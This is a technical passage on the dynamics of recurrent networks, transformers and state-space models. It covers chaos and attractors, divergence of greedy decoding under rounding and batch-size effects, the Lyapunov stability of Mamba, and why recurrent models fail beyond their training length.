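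Laurent and von Brecht began with an untrained LSTM of two units. They drew its weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, rounded them to whole numbers and set the biases to zero. Then they ran it without input from a random start and plotted the two output values for steps 1,000 to 100,000. The points formed a tangle of thin curves, and each magnification showed the same pattern on a finer scale. An attractor with such a fractal structure is called a strange attractor. Most starting states with entries between 0 and 1 led to this one.

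One test of sensitivity used 100,000 copies of a single starting state, with each entry changed by at most 10⁻⁷. After 200 steps, the copies were spread over essentially the whole attractor. Two states on the attractor that started 10⁻⁷ apart had clearly separated after about 50 steps. If the distance grew to order 1 in that time, the largest Lyapunov exponent is about ln(10⁷)/50, or 0.32 per step.

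A GRU with two units also had a strange attractor. The continuous-time version of such a network that Jordan and colleagues studied cannot be chaotic, so the chaos here depends on updating the state in discrete steps.

### A trained LSTM with and without text

Laurent and von Brecht trained an LSTM with 228 units on Penn Treebank, a corpus of about a million words with a vocabulary of 10,000. They then set its input to zero, started two copies from states that differed by at most 10⁻⁷ in each entry, and plotted one unit of each copy for 1,600 steps. The two plots matched at first and then separated, and neither settled into a repeating pattern. When both copies read the same real text instead, even states that started far apart came together after about 70 steps.

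Input can suppress chaos by pushing units towards their limits. In a plain tanh network, the factor 1 − h² scales the effect of small differences in the old state on each entry of the new one, where h is the new entry's value. This factor is 1 at h = 0 but only about 0.1 at h = 0.95, so a strong input that drives h close to 1 makes these differences matter much less. Engelken and colleagues found a similar effect in large random networks, where fluctuating input can drastically reduce both the dimension of the attractor and the rate at which small uncertainties grow.

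| Map | Laurent and von Brecht's LSTM | Vakilipourtakalou and Mou's LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Undriven | Irregular, and close orbits separate | All runs approach one fixed point |
| Driven by text | Different starts converge in about 70 steps | Not tested |
| Closed loop | Not tested | All runs end in periodic words |

The two studies conflict only on the undriven map. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou describe their networks for this test as trained without input, whereas Laurent and von Brecht trained theirs on text and removed the input afterwards. The training methods also differed. One study tested for chaos by following a pair of nearby states, while the other looked for periods in the emitted words and plotted the states in two dimensions. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou attribute chaos to special weights, but this does not fit the 228-unit LSTM well, because its weights came from ordinary training.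 With one trained example, we can't tell how common such chaos is.

This conflict matters less for text generation than it seems, because the model receives a token as input at every step. The words it generates may dominate its state much as outside text does, which would be consistent with the periodic runs.

### A network that cannot be chaotic without input

Laurent and von Brecht also designed a recurrent network whose undriven map is provably not chaotic. They call it the chaos-free network, and its update is

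h_t = θ_t ⊙ tanh(h_{t-1}) + η_t ⊙ tanh(W x_t)

The network computes the gates θ_t and η_t from the old state and the new input, and their entries lie between 0 and 1. Unlike in an LSTM or GRU, no matrix mixes the entries of the old state inside the tanh, so one entry can influence another only through the gates.

The proof takes a few lines. Without input, the second term vanishes, so after the first step every entry of the state lies between −1 and 1. The gate θ_t is a sigmoid function of these bounded entries, so none of its entries can exceed some number c below 1. Because |tanh(x)| is never larger than |x|, each entry satisfies

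|h_t| ≤ c |h_{t-1}|

After k steps, at most c^k of the entry remains. Every orbit therefore converges to zero, the only attractor. The same holds for a stack of such layers, although the higher layers decay more slowly. In a trained two-layer network, the slowest units in the first layer kept a trace of the text for 10 to 20 steps after the input stopped, and the slowest units in the second layer kept one for about 100 steps.

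The network predicts text almost as well as an LSTM of the same size. The table gives perplexities, where lower is better. Dropout randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting. Text8 is a corpus of 100 million characters.

| Data and model size | LSTM | Chaos-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 5 million parameters, no dropout | 105.1 | 106.3 |
| Penn Treebank, 20 million, dropout | 74.3 | 74.9 |
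| Penn Treebank, 50 million, dropout | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| Text8, 46.4 million, no dropout | 139.9 | 142.0 |

Laurent and von Brecht conclude that the ability to behave chaotically cannot explain why LSTMs predict words well. Their evidence is good at the scale they tested. But perplexity measures prediction on the driven map, where their LSTM was not chaotic either. They also did not compare the texts the two networks generate.

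The proof does not carry over to generation. Suppose the chaos-free network reads the same token at every step and θ_t stays close to zero. Its update is then approximately

h_t = a ⊙ σ(U h_{t-1} + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function and a, b and U are constant. This is an ordinary recurrent network with sigmoid units, and such networks can be chaotic if the weights in U are large enough. The name "chaos-free" is therefore only guaranteed to fit when there is no input.

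### How two runs split at a token choice

In the one-number model, two runs can separate at the threshold even though every update is a contraction. The table shows one such pair step by step.

| Step | Run A | Token A emits | Run B | Token B emits | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 1 | 0.501 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.7495 | 0 | 0.2505 | 1 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.3748 | 1 | 0.6253 | 0 | 0.2505 |
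| 3 | 0.6874 | 0 | 0.3126 | 1 | 0.3748 |
| 4 | 0.3437 | 1 | 0.6563 | 0 | 0.3126 |

The runs end up one step apart on the same cycle, so their distance approaches 1/3. They separate in a single step, and neither run becomes harder to predict afterward.

We can distinguish such a jump from chaos by shrinking the initial difference, which makes separation rarer in the one-number model but only delays it in a chaotic system. In the one-number model, about one in 1,000 pairs of starting states between 0 and 1 that are 0.001 apart has the threshold between them. The two states in every other pair emit the same tokens forever and converge. For pairs a millionth apart, the share that separates falls to about one in a million. In the chaotic map that doubles a number and discards the whole-number part, almost every pair 0.001 apart separates after about 10 steps, and almost every pair a millionth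 apart separates after about 20.

When a model with a large vocabulary generates a long text, near-ties between candidate tokens are common. A disturbance that shrinks quickly can change the outcome only at the first few. But some disturbances persist, such as a slight change to a prompt that the model processes again at every step, or rounding errors that recur at every step. Suppose such a disturbance has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing any given token. Then half of all pairs of runs will have split after about 693 tokens, even though no difference grew exponentially. After the split, the two runs have different inputs, and with a large vocabulary they need not reach the same cycle.

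### A reasoning model with a slightly altered prompt

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used greedy decoding and changed only the prompt's embeddings, by adding a random vector. In most experiments the vector's length, measured across all the prompt's embeddings together, was 0.00035 or 0.0004. A much larger vector might have changed the first token, while a much smaller one would have been lost to rounding in the model's 16-bit arithmetic.

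About 90% of the pairs of runs separated in the same way. At first both runs produced identical tokens and differed only in their hidden vectors. The distance between these vectors sometimes shrank, which gives a negative exponent for this phase. Once a token differed, the distance rose abruptly and then levelled off, so exponential curves fitted the growth poorly.

The growth looked smoother when measured by comparing vectors that a separate program computed for each sentence of the output. Each vector combines many tokens, so this smoothing doesn't show that the underlying separation is gradual.

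Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back the model's attention could reach. With a window of one token, no disturbance could spread and the runs never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost at once. At intermediate lengths, most of the window was unperturbed text, and the first generated tokens stayed the same. Once these identical tokens filled the window, the model could no longer attend to the altered prompt, so the runs never separated. With long windows, the runs did separate, but later than with very short ones. The researchers conclude that attention carries the disturbance forward.

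The recurrence plots differed between layers. In the first layer they consisted mostly of isolated dots, as they would for noise. In the last layer they contained many short diagonals of different lengths, as well as blocks where the state stayed in one region for a while, often until the text changed topic. Judging by estimates of correlation dimension, first-layer vectors resembled random ones, while last-layer vectors lay on a structure with far fewer dimensions than the hidden vector's 1,536. When the model sampled its tokens at a temperature of 0.6, the pattern in the last layer broke down.

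### Is this chaos?

The argument for chaos is that the runs fit its informal description. Greedy decoding is deterministic, the hidden vectors stay bounded, the recorded texts do not simply repeat, and a barely measurable change to the prompt leads to a different text. Jaca and colleagues add that attention and feed-forward layers can stretch small disturbances while normalisation limits them, which resembles the stretching and folding in classical chaotic systems. They place the model near the "edge of chaos", the boundary between settled and chaotic motion, and describe their results as consistent evidence that such behaviour is possible.

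The strongest objection to interpreting this as chaos is that the distance between the two runs often failed to grow while their tokens were still the same, which is when exponential separation should begin. After the first different token, the runs read different texts, so their hidden vectors would differ even in a model that contracts strongly. Jumps at token choices would produce the observed pattern.

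The experiment with limited attention supports the same conclusion. If small differences grew by themselves from token to token, the runs should have separated even after the altered prompt left the attention window, but at intermediate window lengths they did not. A transformer with full attention attends to the altered prompt at every step, so the change acts more like a permanently altered setting than a disturbance to the starting state. A purely recurrent model cannot go back to its prompt, so the disturbance would last only as long as the model's state retained it, and the runs might separate less often.

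Neither the recurrence plots nor the dimension estimates settle the question. Short diagonals can arise because language reuses phrases and sentence patterns, and Farid found plenty of diagonal structure in randomly sampled text. A useful control would be to plot the model's hidden vectors in the same way while it processes a human-written text. Jaca and colleagues found that the model's table of token embeddings, which is fixed and has no dynamics, also has a much lower dimension than random vectors.

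A stricter test would repeat the experiment in 64-bit arithmetic with disturbances of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and so on. If the system were chaotic, each hundredfold reduction in the disturbance would delay the first different token by the same number of steps, whereas if jumps alone caused the separation, smaller disturbances would make it rarer. According to Farid, nobody has yet measured the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary text generation in a language model.

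### Chaos when the model feeds back an average token

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, measured such exponents in a related loop that has no jumps. Instead of one chosen token, each transformer received the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times that of "dog". A reasoning method called Soft Thinking works similarly. Jones kept the prompt fixed and let each new average replace the last, so the state is a single vector that does not grow with the text.

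This loop can be chaotic. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a fixed vector added inside Qwen2.5-0.5B, a technique called steering. In one region of these settings, about 30% of the combinations had a positive largest Lyapunov exponent and no detectable period. Jones ran 192 of these combinations for 100,000 steps. Of these, 143 never reached a cycle, and the other 49 were long transients that eventually did. Temperature alone, without steering, produced chaos in 11 of 14 models.

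Smoothing the one-number model shows how this relates to jumps. Let the next state be 0.5h + 0.5p, where p = 1/(1 + e^((h − 0.5)/T)) is the probability of token 1. At h = 0.5, the derivative of this update is 0.5 − 1/(8T), which is −2 at T = 0.05 and −12 at T = 0.01. Lowering the temperature makes the slope steeper and confines it to a narrower range of states, until at T = 0 the update jumps at h = 0.5. Averaging therefore replaces the all-or-nothing split between nearby states with stretching that a Lyapunov exponent can measure. Whether the model is chaotic depends on how often the orbit visits the steep part.

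At zero temperature, Jones's loop can receive only one of 151,936 token embeddings at each step, so it must eventually repeat. The result therefore shows that a trained language model can be chaotic when it feeds back averages of token embeddings, but not whether ordinary greedy generation can be chaotic. It also provides little evidence about recurrent states. Jones found chaos in two Qwen3.5 models, which have recurrent layers, but every step restarts from the same prompt, so those layers carry nothing from one step to the next.

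### Rounding and batch size

In practice, the small differences between runs usually come from arithmetic, where rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding 1 then gives 1.0078 after rounding. If we add 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds to 1, and it rounds to 1 again when we add 0.0027.

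This order can change with the number of users' requests a server processes together, because the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch sizes as the largest source of differing outputs. A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get two answers because other people's requests have changed. The GPU does not change the order at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gets identical bits every time. A forum summary of that work reports 80 different completions in 1,000 runs of one prompt, and 1,000 identical completions once the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch.

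Yuan and colleagues measured the effect under greedy decoding with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of maths problems, the generated text differed between settings for over 90% of the examples in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. On a harder set of 30 problems, the accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 settings, or nearly three problems. In one pair of runs, the texts diverged when the first run chose "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have", and the second chose "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

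In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated texts diverge because small numerical errors build up or because the top two tokens are nearly tied. They compared bfloat16 with FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing, on the same hardware. Depending on the model and task, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different texts in the two formats. In a small model, 59 of 100 maths prompts diverged. At the step where they diverged, the median gap between the two highest logits was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties in bfloat16. Where the texts agreed, the median gap was about 5.9.

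A token can hardly change unless the gap is small, so this contrast alone proves little. More informatively, the error accumulated over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish steps where the token changed from steps where it stayed the same. Du and colleagues then recomputed only the logits in 32-bit arithmetic, and only when the gap was below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points. Recomputing more of the network lowered agreement from 63% to 44%. The benefit disappeared for batches of 8 or more, where errors from the earlier layers dominated. So for small batches, near-ties explain most of the differences that this repair could remove.

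Rounding errors can also grow within a single pass through the layers. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) describes an "avalanche effect" in early transformer layers, where a tiny disturbance either grows quickly or disappears. Because this growth happens across layers, it can change the generated token without any chaotic motion from token to token.

Irreproducible output is not a sign of chaos at the precision most models use, bfloat16. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the software grouped them into batches. The most probable tokens eventually differed between runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones, and the chaotic runs separated at about the time expected from their Lyapunov exponents. In bfloat16, however, almost all the loops separated within one or two steps, including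 the periodic ones.

Different texts can still give the same answer. When Du and colleagues had TinyLlama-1.1B write programs in the two number formats, only 32% of the texts were identical, but every program had the same outcome in both formats. In Jones's tests of ordinary greedy reasoning, changing the batch size changed 2.3% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to school maths problems. In three reasoning models that sampled their tokens, answers changed only on problems where at least one run had reached its length limit. However, Du and colleagues also found that for one 3-billion-parameter model, changing the number format changed whether the answer was correct on 19% of school maths problems.

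These measurements come from transformers, but we can estimate the effect of rounding on a recurrent layer. Suppose two runs read the same tokens, the layer has a constant decay α, and each step adds a rounding difference of at most ε. The differences add up to at most ε/(1 − α), which is 100ε for α = 0.99 and 1,000ε for α = 0.999. The error stays bounded however long the text is, but it is larger in heads with long memories. It won't break a loop in which each chosen token leads the runner-up by a wide margin, so a model stuck in a loop should often be easier to reproduce than one writing varied text.

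### Would more irregular dynamics help?

If training encouraged chaos, as Vakilipourtakalou and Mou propose, a greedy model would avoid exact repetition as long as its state kept moving irregularly. It would also amplify rounding differences, making its output harder to reproduce and debug.

The evidence that chaos improves writing is weak. The chaos-free network shows that a model can predict words well even if it is not chaotic when run without input, but a comparison of how often it and an LSTM fall into loops would be more relevant here. Jones tested whether chaos was related to accuracy on 4,000 multiplication problems. In ordinary sampled generation, accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts whose averaged loop was chaotic, but the gap vanished after Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems. Light steering that changed whether the loop was chaotic also made no clear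 difference to accuracy.

Random sampling can supply variation without chaos in the state update. Geng and colleagues found that it delayed repetition when models repeatedly rewrote sentences. Its strength is easy to adjust, and a fixed random seed makes it repeatable if the arithmetic is also repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) defends variability in a model's outputs against attempts to make inference fully deterministic. Despite the paper's title, this is a separate proposal from making the state update chaotic.

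Irregular motion can also produce repetitive text. In one of Jones's chaotic loops, the most probable tokens formed paragraphs beginning "The question" and "The existence" in an order that never settled, with hardly anything else in between.

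## Stable updates and untrained states in state-space models

Chaos requires an update that amplifies small differences in the state. A single Mamba layer reading a given text cannot amplify them, whatever its weights, because each step multiplies the old state by a number between 0 and 1. Its state can still move far outside the range it covered in training.

### How the decay factor stays below 1

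The decay of a Mamba-2 head is α_t = exp(−Δ_t exp(A)). The layer computes the step size as

Δ_t = ln(1 + e^(z_t))

where z_t is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant. This function, known as softplus, is positive for every z_t, and exp(A) is positive for every A. The exponent in the decay is therefore always negative, so α_t lies between 0 and 1. Substituting the step size into the decay gives

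α_t = (1/(1 + e^(z_t)))^(exp(A))

This is a sigmoid gate, like the gate f in an LSTM, raised to a learned power. With A = 0 and z_t = 0, half of the old state survives each step. With z_t = −10, the factor is 0.99995, so the old state takes about 15,000 tokens to decay by half.

Training can push the decay factor arbitrarily close to 1. In a trained model, however, normalisation limits the size of the layer's inputs, so z_t has a minimum and each head's decay factor has a maximum below 1. For given inputs, the update is therefore a contraction, though possibly an extremely weak one.

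### The stability theorem

The official instructions for Mamba warned against training it in 16-bit arithmetic because its recurrent updates might amplify rounding errors. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) answered this concern in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* by proving that the largest Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba layer is never positive.

The proof is short because the coordinates of the state don't mix. The Jacobian of one step is a diagonal matrix with entries exp(Δ_t a_i), where a_i = −exp(A_i) is negative. Multiplying the Jacobians of T steps adds up their exponents, and the norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry. For the coordinate i that decays most slowly,

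λ_max = a_i × (average of Δ_t over the text)

The first factor is never positive and the second is never negative, so λ_max is at most 0. The layer's output is a multiple of its state at each step, so Halloran and colleagues extend the result to the output.

The exponent is the average logarithm of the decay factor, so a constant factor of 0.99 gives about −0.01 per token. With constant decay, the exponent is also −1 divided by the number of tokens it takes for a past token's weight to fall to 37%, which gives about −0.016 at the 64-token threshold that Chang and colleagues use for long-horizon heads. The argument also works for the later Mamba-3, because a rotation doesn't change the length of a disturbance.

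Halloran and colleagues also measured how much 16-bit arithmetic changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. After fine-tuning in bfloat16, the average change was 0.18 percentage points for Mamba, 0.28 for the Pythia transformers and 0.33 for the OpenELM transformers. Without fine-tuning, the average change in bfloat16 was 0.48 points for Mamba and 0.41 for Pythia. 16-bit arithmetic therefore does little harm to Mamba's accuracy on this test, but this is weak evidence about the recurrence, because transformers lack it and changed by similar amounts. The models also only had to answer questions about a supplied prompt, so a changed token could not affect a long stretch of later text.

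### Where the theorem stops

Halloran and colleagues claim too much when they write that nearby orbits eventually converge to the same fixed point or cycle if the largest exponent is zero or negative. If the exponent is negative, two copies that read the same text approach each other, but varied text keeps both moving. If it is zero, the copies may not converge. Suppose the decay factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, with the factor at step t equal to 1 − 1/(t+1)². Every factor is below 1, but their product approaches 1/2, so half of the initial difference remains. The average logarithm of the factors tends to zero, which the theorem allows.

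The theorem covers one layer with given inputs. Suppose that every decay factor in a stack stays below some bound less than 1, and that the computations between layers don't amplify differences without limit. Then two copies of the stack that start in different states and process the same text converge from the bottom layer upwards, the same order in which layers come to rest under a constant token. Under the driven map, the effect of the starting state therefore fades throughout the stack.

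In a closed loop, the two copies can receive different inputs. A changed token changes the step size, what the layer writes and where, and this may change every later token. If the copies differ in one token and agree afterwards, a difference D in the state shrinks to α^k D after k more tokens. If they keep emitting different tokens, each step can add another difference of size D, and the total can grow to D/(1 − α), the same kind of bound as for rounding errors. Under greedy decoding, a contracting layer becomes at best a piecewise contraction, so two texts can stay different forever even if every exponent in the theorem is negative.

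### Decay, alternation and rotation

If a linear layer has constant coefficients and receives no new input, each step multiplies every component of its state by a corresponding eigenvalue, which determines how that component changes.

| Eigenvalue | Successive values, starting from 1 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | Decays without changing sign |
| −0.9 | −0.9, 0.81, −0.73 | Alternates in sign and decays |
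| −1 | −1, 1, −1 | Alternates forever |
| 0.9 with a rotation of 120° | lengths 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | Returns to its first direction every three steps, shorter each time |

Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 allow only the first kind of motion, which limits what they can compute. One example involves parity, the task of reporting whether a text contains an odd or even number of 1s. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that linear recurrent models with finite precision cannot solve parity for texts of arbitrary length if all their eigenvalues are real and nonnegative. When such a layer reads a long series of 1s, its state either converges or grows steadily in one direction. Eventually rounding makes the states after odd and even counts indistinguishable.

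A single eigenvalue of −1 is enough to compute parity. The layer keeps its state when it reads 0 and computes h_t = 1 − h_{t-1} when it reads 1. If the state starts at 0, it is 1 after an odd number of 1s and 0 after an even number. Counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues, because real ones produce at most two alternating values in a single layer. A rotation by 120° produces the three values.

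To allow negative eigenvalues, Grazzi and colleagues replaced each Mamba decay factor s with 2s − 1. They also let β be as large as 2 in DeltaNet, which is similar to Gated DeltaNet but lacks the overall decay. DeltaNet's erasure step multiplies the content stored under a key by 1 − β, so a β above 1 reverses the content's sign. The norm of the transition matrix stays at or below 1, so repeated multiplication cannot make the state explode.

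They trained these models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the change raised parity scores from 0.00 to 1.00 for Mamba and from 0.02 to 1.00 for DeltaNet. On modular arithmetic, DeltaNet rose from 0.31 to 0.97, but Mamba only from 0.10 to 0.24. Mamba still cannot rotate its state because its coordinates don't mix, whereas DeltaNet can combine two successive reflections into a rotation. A DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters trained stably with the wider range and predicted code and mathematics better than the original, though its validation perplexity during training was slightly worse.

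Mamba-3, which *TIDES* (2026) describes as the only member of the Mamba family with complex dynamics, can solve parity by rotating its state half a turn at every 1. In *Mamba-3*, it scored 100% on parity, compared with 2% without the rotations and 1% for Mamba-2. However, its rotations take place in fixed planes, so their combined effect doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. Order matters when a model has to track five objects that keep changing places. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds an input-dependent reflection, which improved tracking on such permutations and on a simulated shell game.

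Parity is also a practical case where an exponent of zero matters. If two copies of the parity layer start at 0 and 1 and receive the same digits, their states never converge, because each step multiplies their difference by 1 or −1. This is intended, since a layer can count reliably only if its state keeps depending on its starting value. Mamba-3 keeps its decay factor below 1, so its count fades, though it can fade very slowly.

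### Why a linear oscillation is not a limit cycle

A rotation by 120° without decay repeats every three steps from any starting state, but like the map h → 1 − h, it has no limit cycle because its periodic orbits are not isolated. A linear update without input can have no isolated periodic orbit except a fixed point at zero, since making every state in a periodic orbit 1% larger gives another periodic orbit. With any decay the oscillation dies out, and with any growth it becomes unbounded.

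Feedback through the tokens can turn a fading oscillation into a limit cycle. In one example, the state is an arrow in the plane that turns by 120° and shrinks to 90% of its length at every step. The model emits token 1 if the arrow points to the right of the vertical axis and token 0 otherwise. Reading token 1 also adds an arrow of length 1 in the direction 120° to the state, while reading token 0 adds nothing.

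An arrow of length r that points exactly right emits 1, and its length becomes 0.9r + 1. It now points to the left, so the next two tokens are 0 and the arrow only turns and shrinks. After three steps it points right again, with length

0.729r + 0.81

The text repeats 1, 0, 0. A state vector that starts with length 1 grows to 1.54 after the first round and 1.93 after the second, while one that starts with length 10 shrinks to 8.10 and then 6.71. Both lengths approach 2.99, where the token adds as much in each round as the decay removes. The size of the final cycle therefore doesn't depend on the vector's initial length.

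Rotation also complicates the search for cycles in recorded states. *Mamba-3* shows that a program can produce the same output without rotating the state, by adding up the angles and applying them to what the layer writes and reads. The stored numbers then describe the state in a rotating frame. If the model reads one token forever, the actual state comes to rest while the stored state can keep circling. A researcher testing whether the state returns exactly to an earlier value should therefore first undo the accumulated rotation.

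### A stable state that is nowhere near rest

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the first token's contribution remained in Mamba-2 after 8,000 tokens. Among eight heads in one layer, three retained more than 99.7%. If the decay factor is constant, a retention of 0.997 means that

ln α = ln(0.997)/8,000 ≈ −3.8 × 10⁻⁷

The time constant is therefore about 2.7 million tokens. The Lyapunov exponent is negative, as the theorem requires, but it is far too close to zero to matter within an ordinary text. If such a head received the same token repeatedly, its state would approach a fixed point as follows.

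| Tokens read | Share of the resting state | Size relative to 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 16,000 | 0.6% | 2 |
| 128,000 | 4.7% | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 31% | 104 |
| 12,300,000 | 99% | 330 |

During training, this head behaves like a running total. Its resting state is more than 300 times as large as any state the rest of the network has learned to use. In varied text, many contributions to the total partly cancel. If they were unrelated, the total would grow roughly with the square root of the text's length, so doubling it would take four times as many tokens.

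Chen and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic for these tests because computing the decay in bfloat16 introduced errors of around 0.001. A decay factor of 0.999 instead of 0.9999996 would leave only 0.03% of the first token after 8,000 steps.

### Reading past the training length

Chen and colleagues report that the official Mamba-2 models were trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens. Well beyond that length, the models predicted text much worse, and the larger ones deteriorated more. The models were also tested on finding a five-digit number, called a passkey, in a long stretch of repeated filler sentences. All but the smallest were almost perfect up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000, accuracy was poor or zero, even for numbers the model had just read.

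Fading memory cannot explain this, because a decaying state should at least retain the most recent tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to interference. When the layer looks up the content x_s that it stored at step s, it gets

(remaining weight of x_s) × x_s + (overlap with everything else in the state)

The second term vanishes only if the layer wrote all its content in perpendicular directions. A Mamba-2 head has 128 dimensions, so at most 128 perpendicular directions are available for thousands of tokens. If old content hardly decays, the overlap accumulates.

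They also gave the models a prompt of only newline characters. In some heads of the 370-million-parameter model, the mean and variance of the state changed sharply once the prompt exceeded the training length. Most of the increase in variance came from a few channels. A separate memory in each layer, which covers only the last four tokens, was much more stable. Natural text led to similar changes, but the newlines gave the smoothest curves.

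The newline prompt tests the driven map, but it closely resembles a greedy loop. A model stuck on one token also receives the same input at every step, so its state changes as it does in the experiment for as long as the model keeps choosing that token. With a time constant of 2.7 million tokens, no realistic generation would be long enough for the state to reach its fixed point or limit cycle, and the drift might change the most probable token before the state got there.

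Other architectures had the same problem to different degrees. Mamba-1 failed much like Mamba-2, while RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, two recurrent models with smaller states, did better at finding the passkey. On newlines, RWKV-6 and another recurrent model, HGRN-2, began to deteriorate well before their training length. The training length is therefore only a rough boundary, and an unusual text can bring the state to values not seen in training before that point.

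### Forgetting has to be learned

Chen and colleagues suggest that Mamba-2 retains too much because its state is too large for its training texts. If everything fits, the model gains nothing by forgetting. To test this, they trained a model on sequences of 512 tokens and examined it during training. Early versions could still find the passkey in longer texts. With more training, accuracy improved on texts of up to 512 tokens and declined on longer ones.

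They then trained models of different sizes on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. A model counted as having learned to forget if, on prompts of a million tokens, its loss never exceeded twice its highest loss within the training length. The shortest sufficient training length followed a straight line:

T_forget = 5.172 N − 4.469

Here N is the number of entries in the state, in millions, and T is in thousands of tokens. For the 370-million-parameter model, whose state has 12.9 million entries, the line gives about 62,000 tokens, nearly eight times the length reported for its original training. The line is fitted to only a few model sizes. It gives a slightly negative length for the smallest state, which has 0.8 million entries, so it is not reliable for small models.

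The longest text in which a model could find the passkey with over 95% accuracy grew exponentially:

T_recall = 4.756 (1.365^N − 1) − 0.742

For a state with 12.9 million entries, this is about 258,000 tokens, and after further training the 370-million-parameter model was almost perfect at 256,000. Each additional 2.2 million entries roughly doubles the length. The result is better than the forgetting threshold would suggest because the filler sentences repeat, so a longer text contains hardly any more information, and the model has to remember only five digits besides the filler. The same state could not hold 256,000 tokens of varied text.

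Two changes reduced the problem without any training. The first multiplied every decay factor by 0.9999 and everything the layer wrote by 0.75. For the head in the table above, this shortens the time constant from 2.7 million to about 10,000 tokens. If a repeated token normally adds b to the state each time, the modified state settles at about 7,500b. The original state reached about 8,000b by the end of an 8,000-token text, so the modified state stays within that range. Chen and colleagues chose the multipliers by measuring the loss on texts of 32,000 tokens, so the match between these two values may be partly a coincidence. The change also made predictions worse on short texts.

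The second change gives each layer a sliding window. Because the state is a weighted sum, the program can subtract the part that is more than r tokens old:

state of the last r tokens = h_t − (product of the last r decay factors) × h_{t−r}

This also improved predictions beyond the training length without making them worse on short texts. It requires the program to keep a second, delayed copy of the state.

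### States that never occurred in training

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) offers a more general explanation, the "unexplored states hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, a recurrent model fails on long texts because it reaches states distributed differently from those in training. Training usually starts each sequence from a zero state and stops after a fixed number of tokens, so the model encounters only the early part of the orbit.

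They give the training length of the official Mamba-2 models as 2,048 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues give 8,000. If the shorter figure is right, the slow head in the table above would have moved only 0.08% of the way to rest by the end of a training sequence. In the 130-million-parameter model, the standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at 8,192 tokens as at 2,048, and a few heads accounted for most of the increase.

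To see which tokens influenced a prediction, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu removed the beginning of a text and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the models that failed, removing tokens thousands of positions back had a large effect, although such distant tokens should rarely matter in ordinary text. An 85-million-parameter model began to fail only after training on more than 7.5 times the number of tokens recommended for its size by the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline for compute-efficient training. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examines a different influence of the first token, which acts across layers.

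If unfamiliar states are the problem, starting training sequences from more varied states should help. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested four ways of doing this on the official Mamba-2 models, using 100 additional training steps, or about 0.02% of the original training.

| Remedy | Starting state of each training sequence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Independent random numbers with a fixed variance | Slight improvement at 370 million parameters, none at 780 million or 1.3 billion |
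| Fitted noise | Random numbers with the mean and variance of each head's final states | Large improvement at 370 and 780 million, failure at 1.3 billion |
| State passing | The final state of an unrelated sequence, or zero in 10% of cases | Success up to 32,000 tokens at all sizes |
| Truncated backpropagation through time | The final state of the previous part of the same text | About the same as state passing |

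The remedy worked better when the starting states more closely resembled real ones, which supports the hypothesis. With 500 training steps, state passing extended the usable length from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. It did this without ever showing the model a coherent long text, so long training texts are not strictly necessary.

The models also became better at using distant information. State passing improved results on BABILong, a test with facts hidden in long texts, at lengths of up to 256,000 tokens. After fine-tuning with fitted noise on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the 780-million-parameter model found every passkey in sequences of 256,000 tokens. A small model trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens was tested on sequences of 300, and state passing raised its share of correct characters from 27% to 47%.

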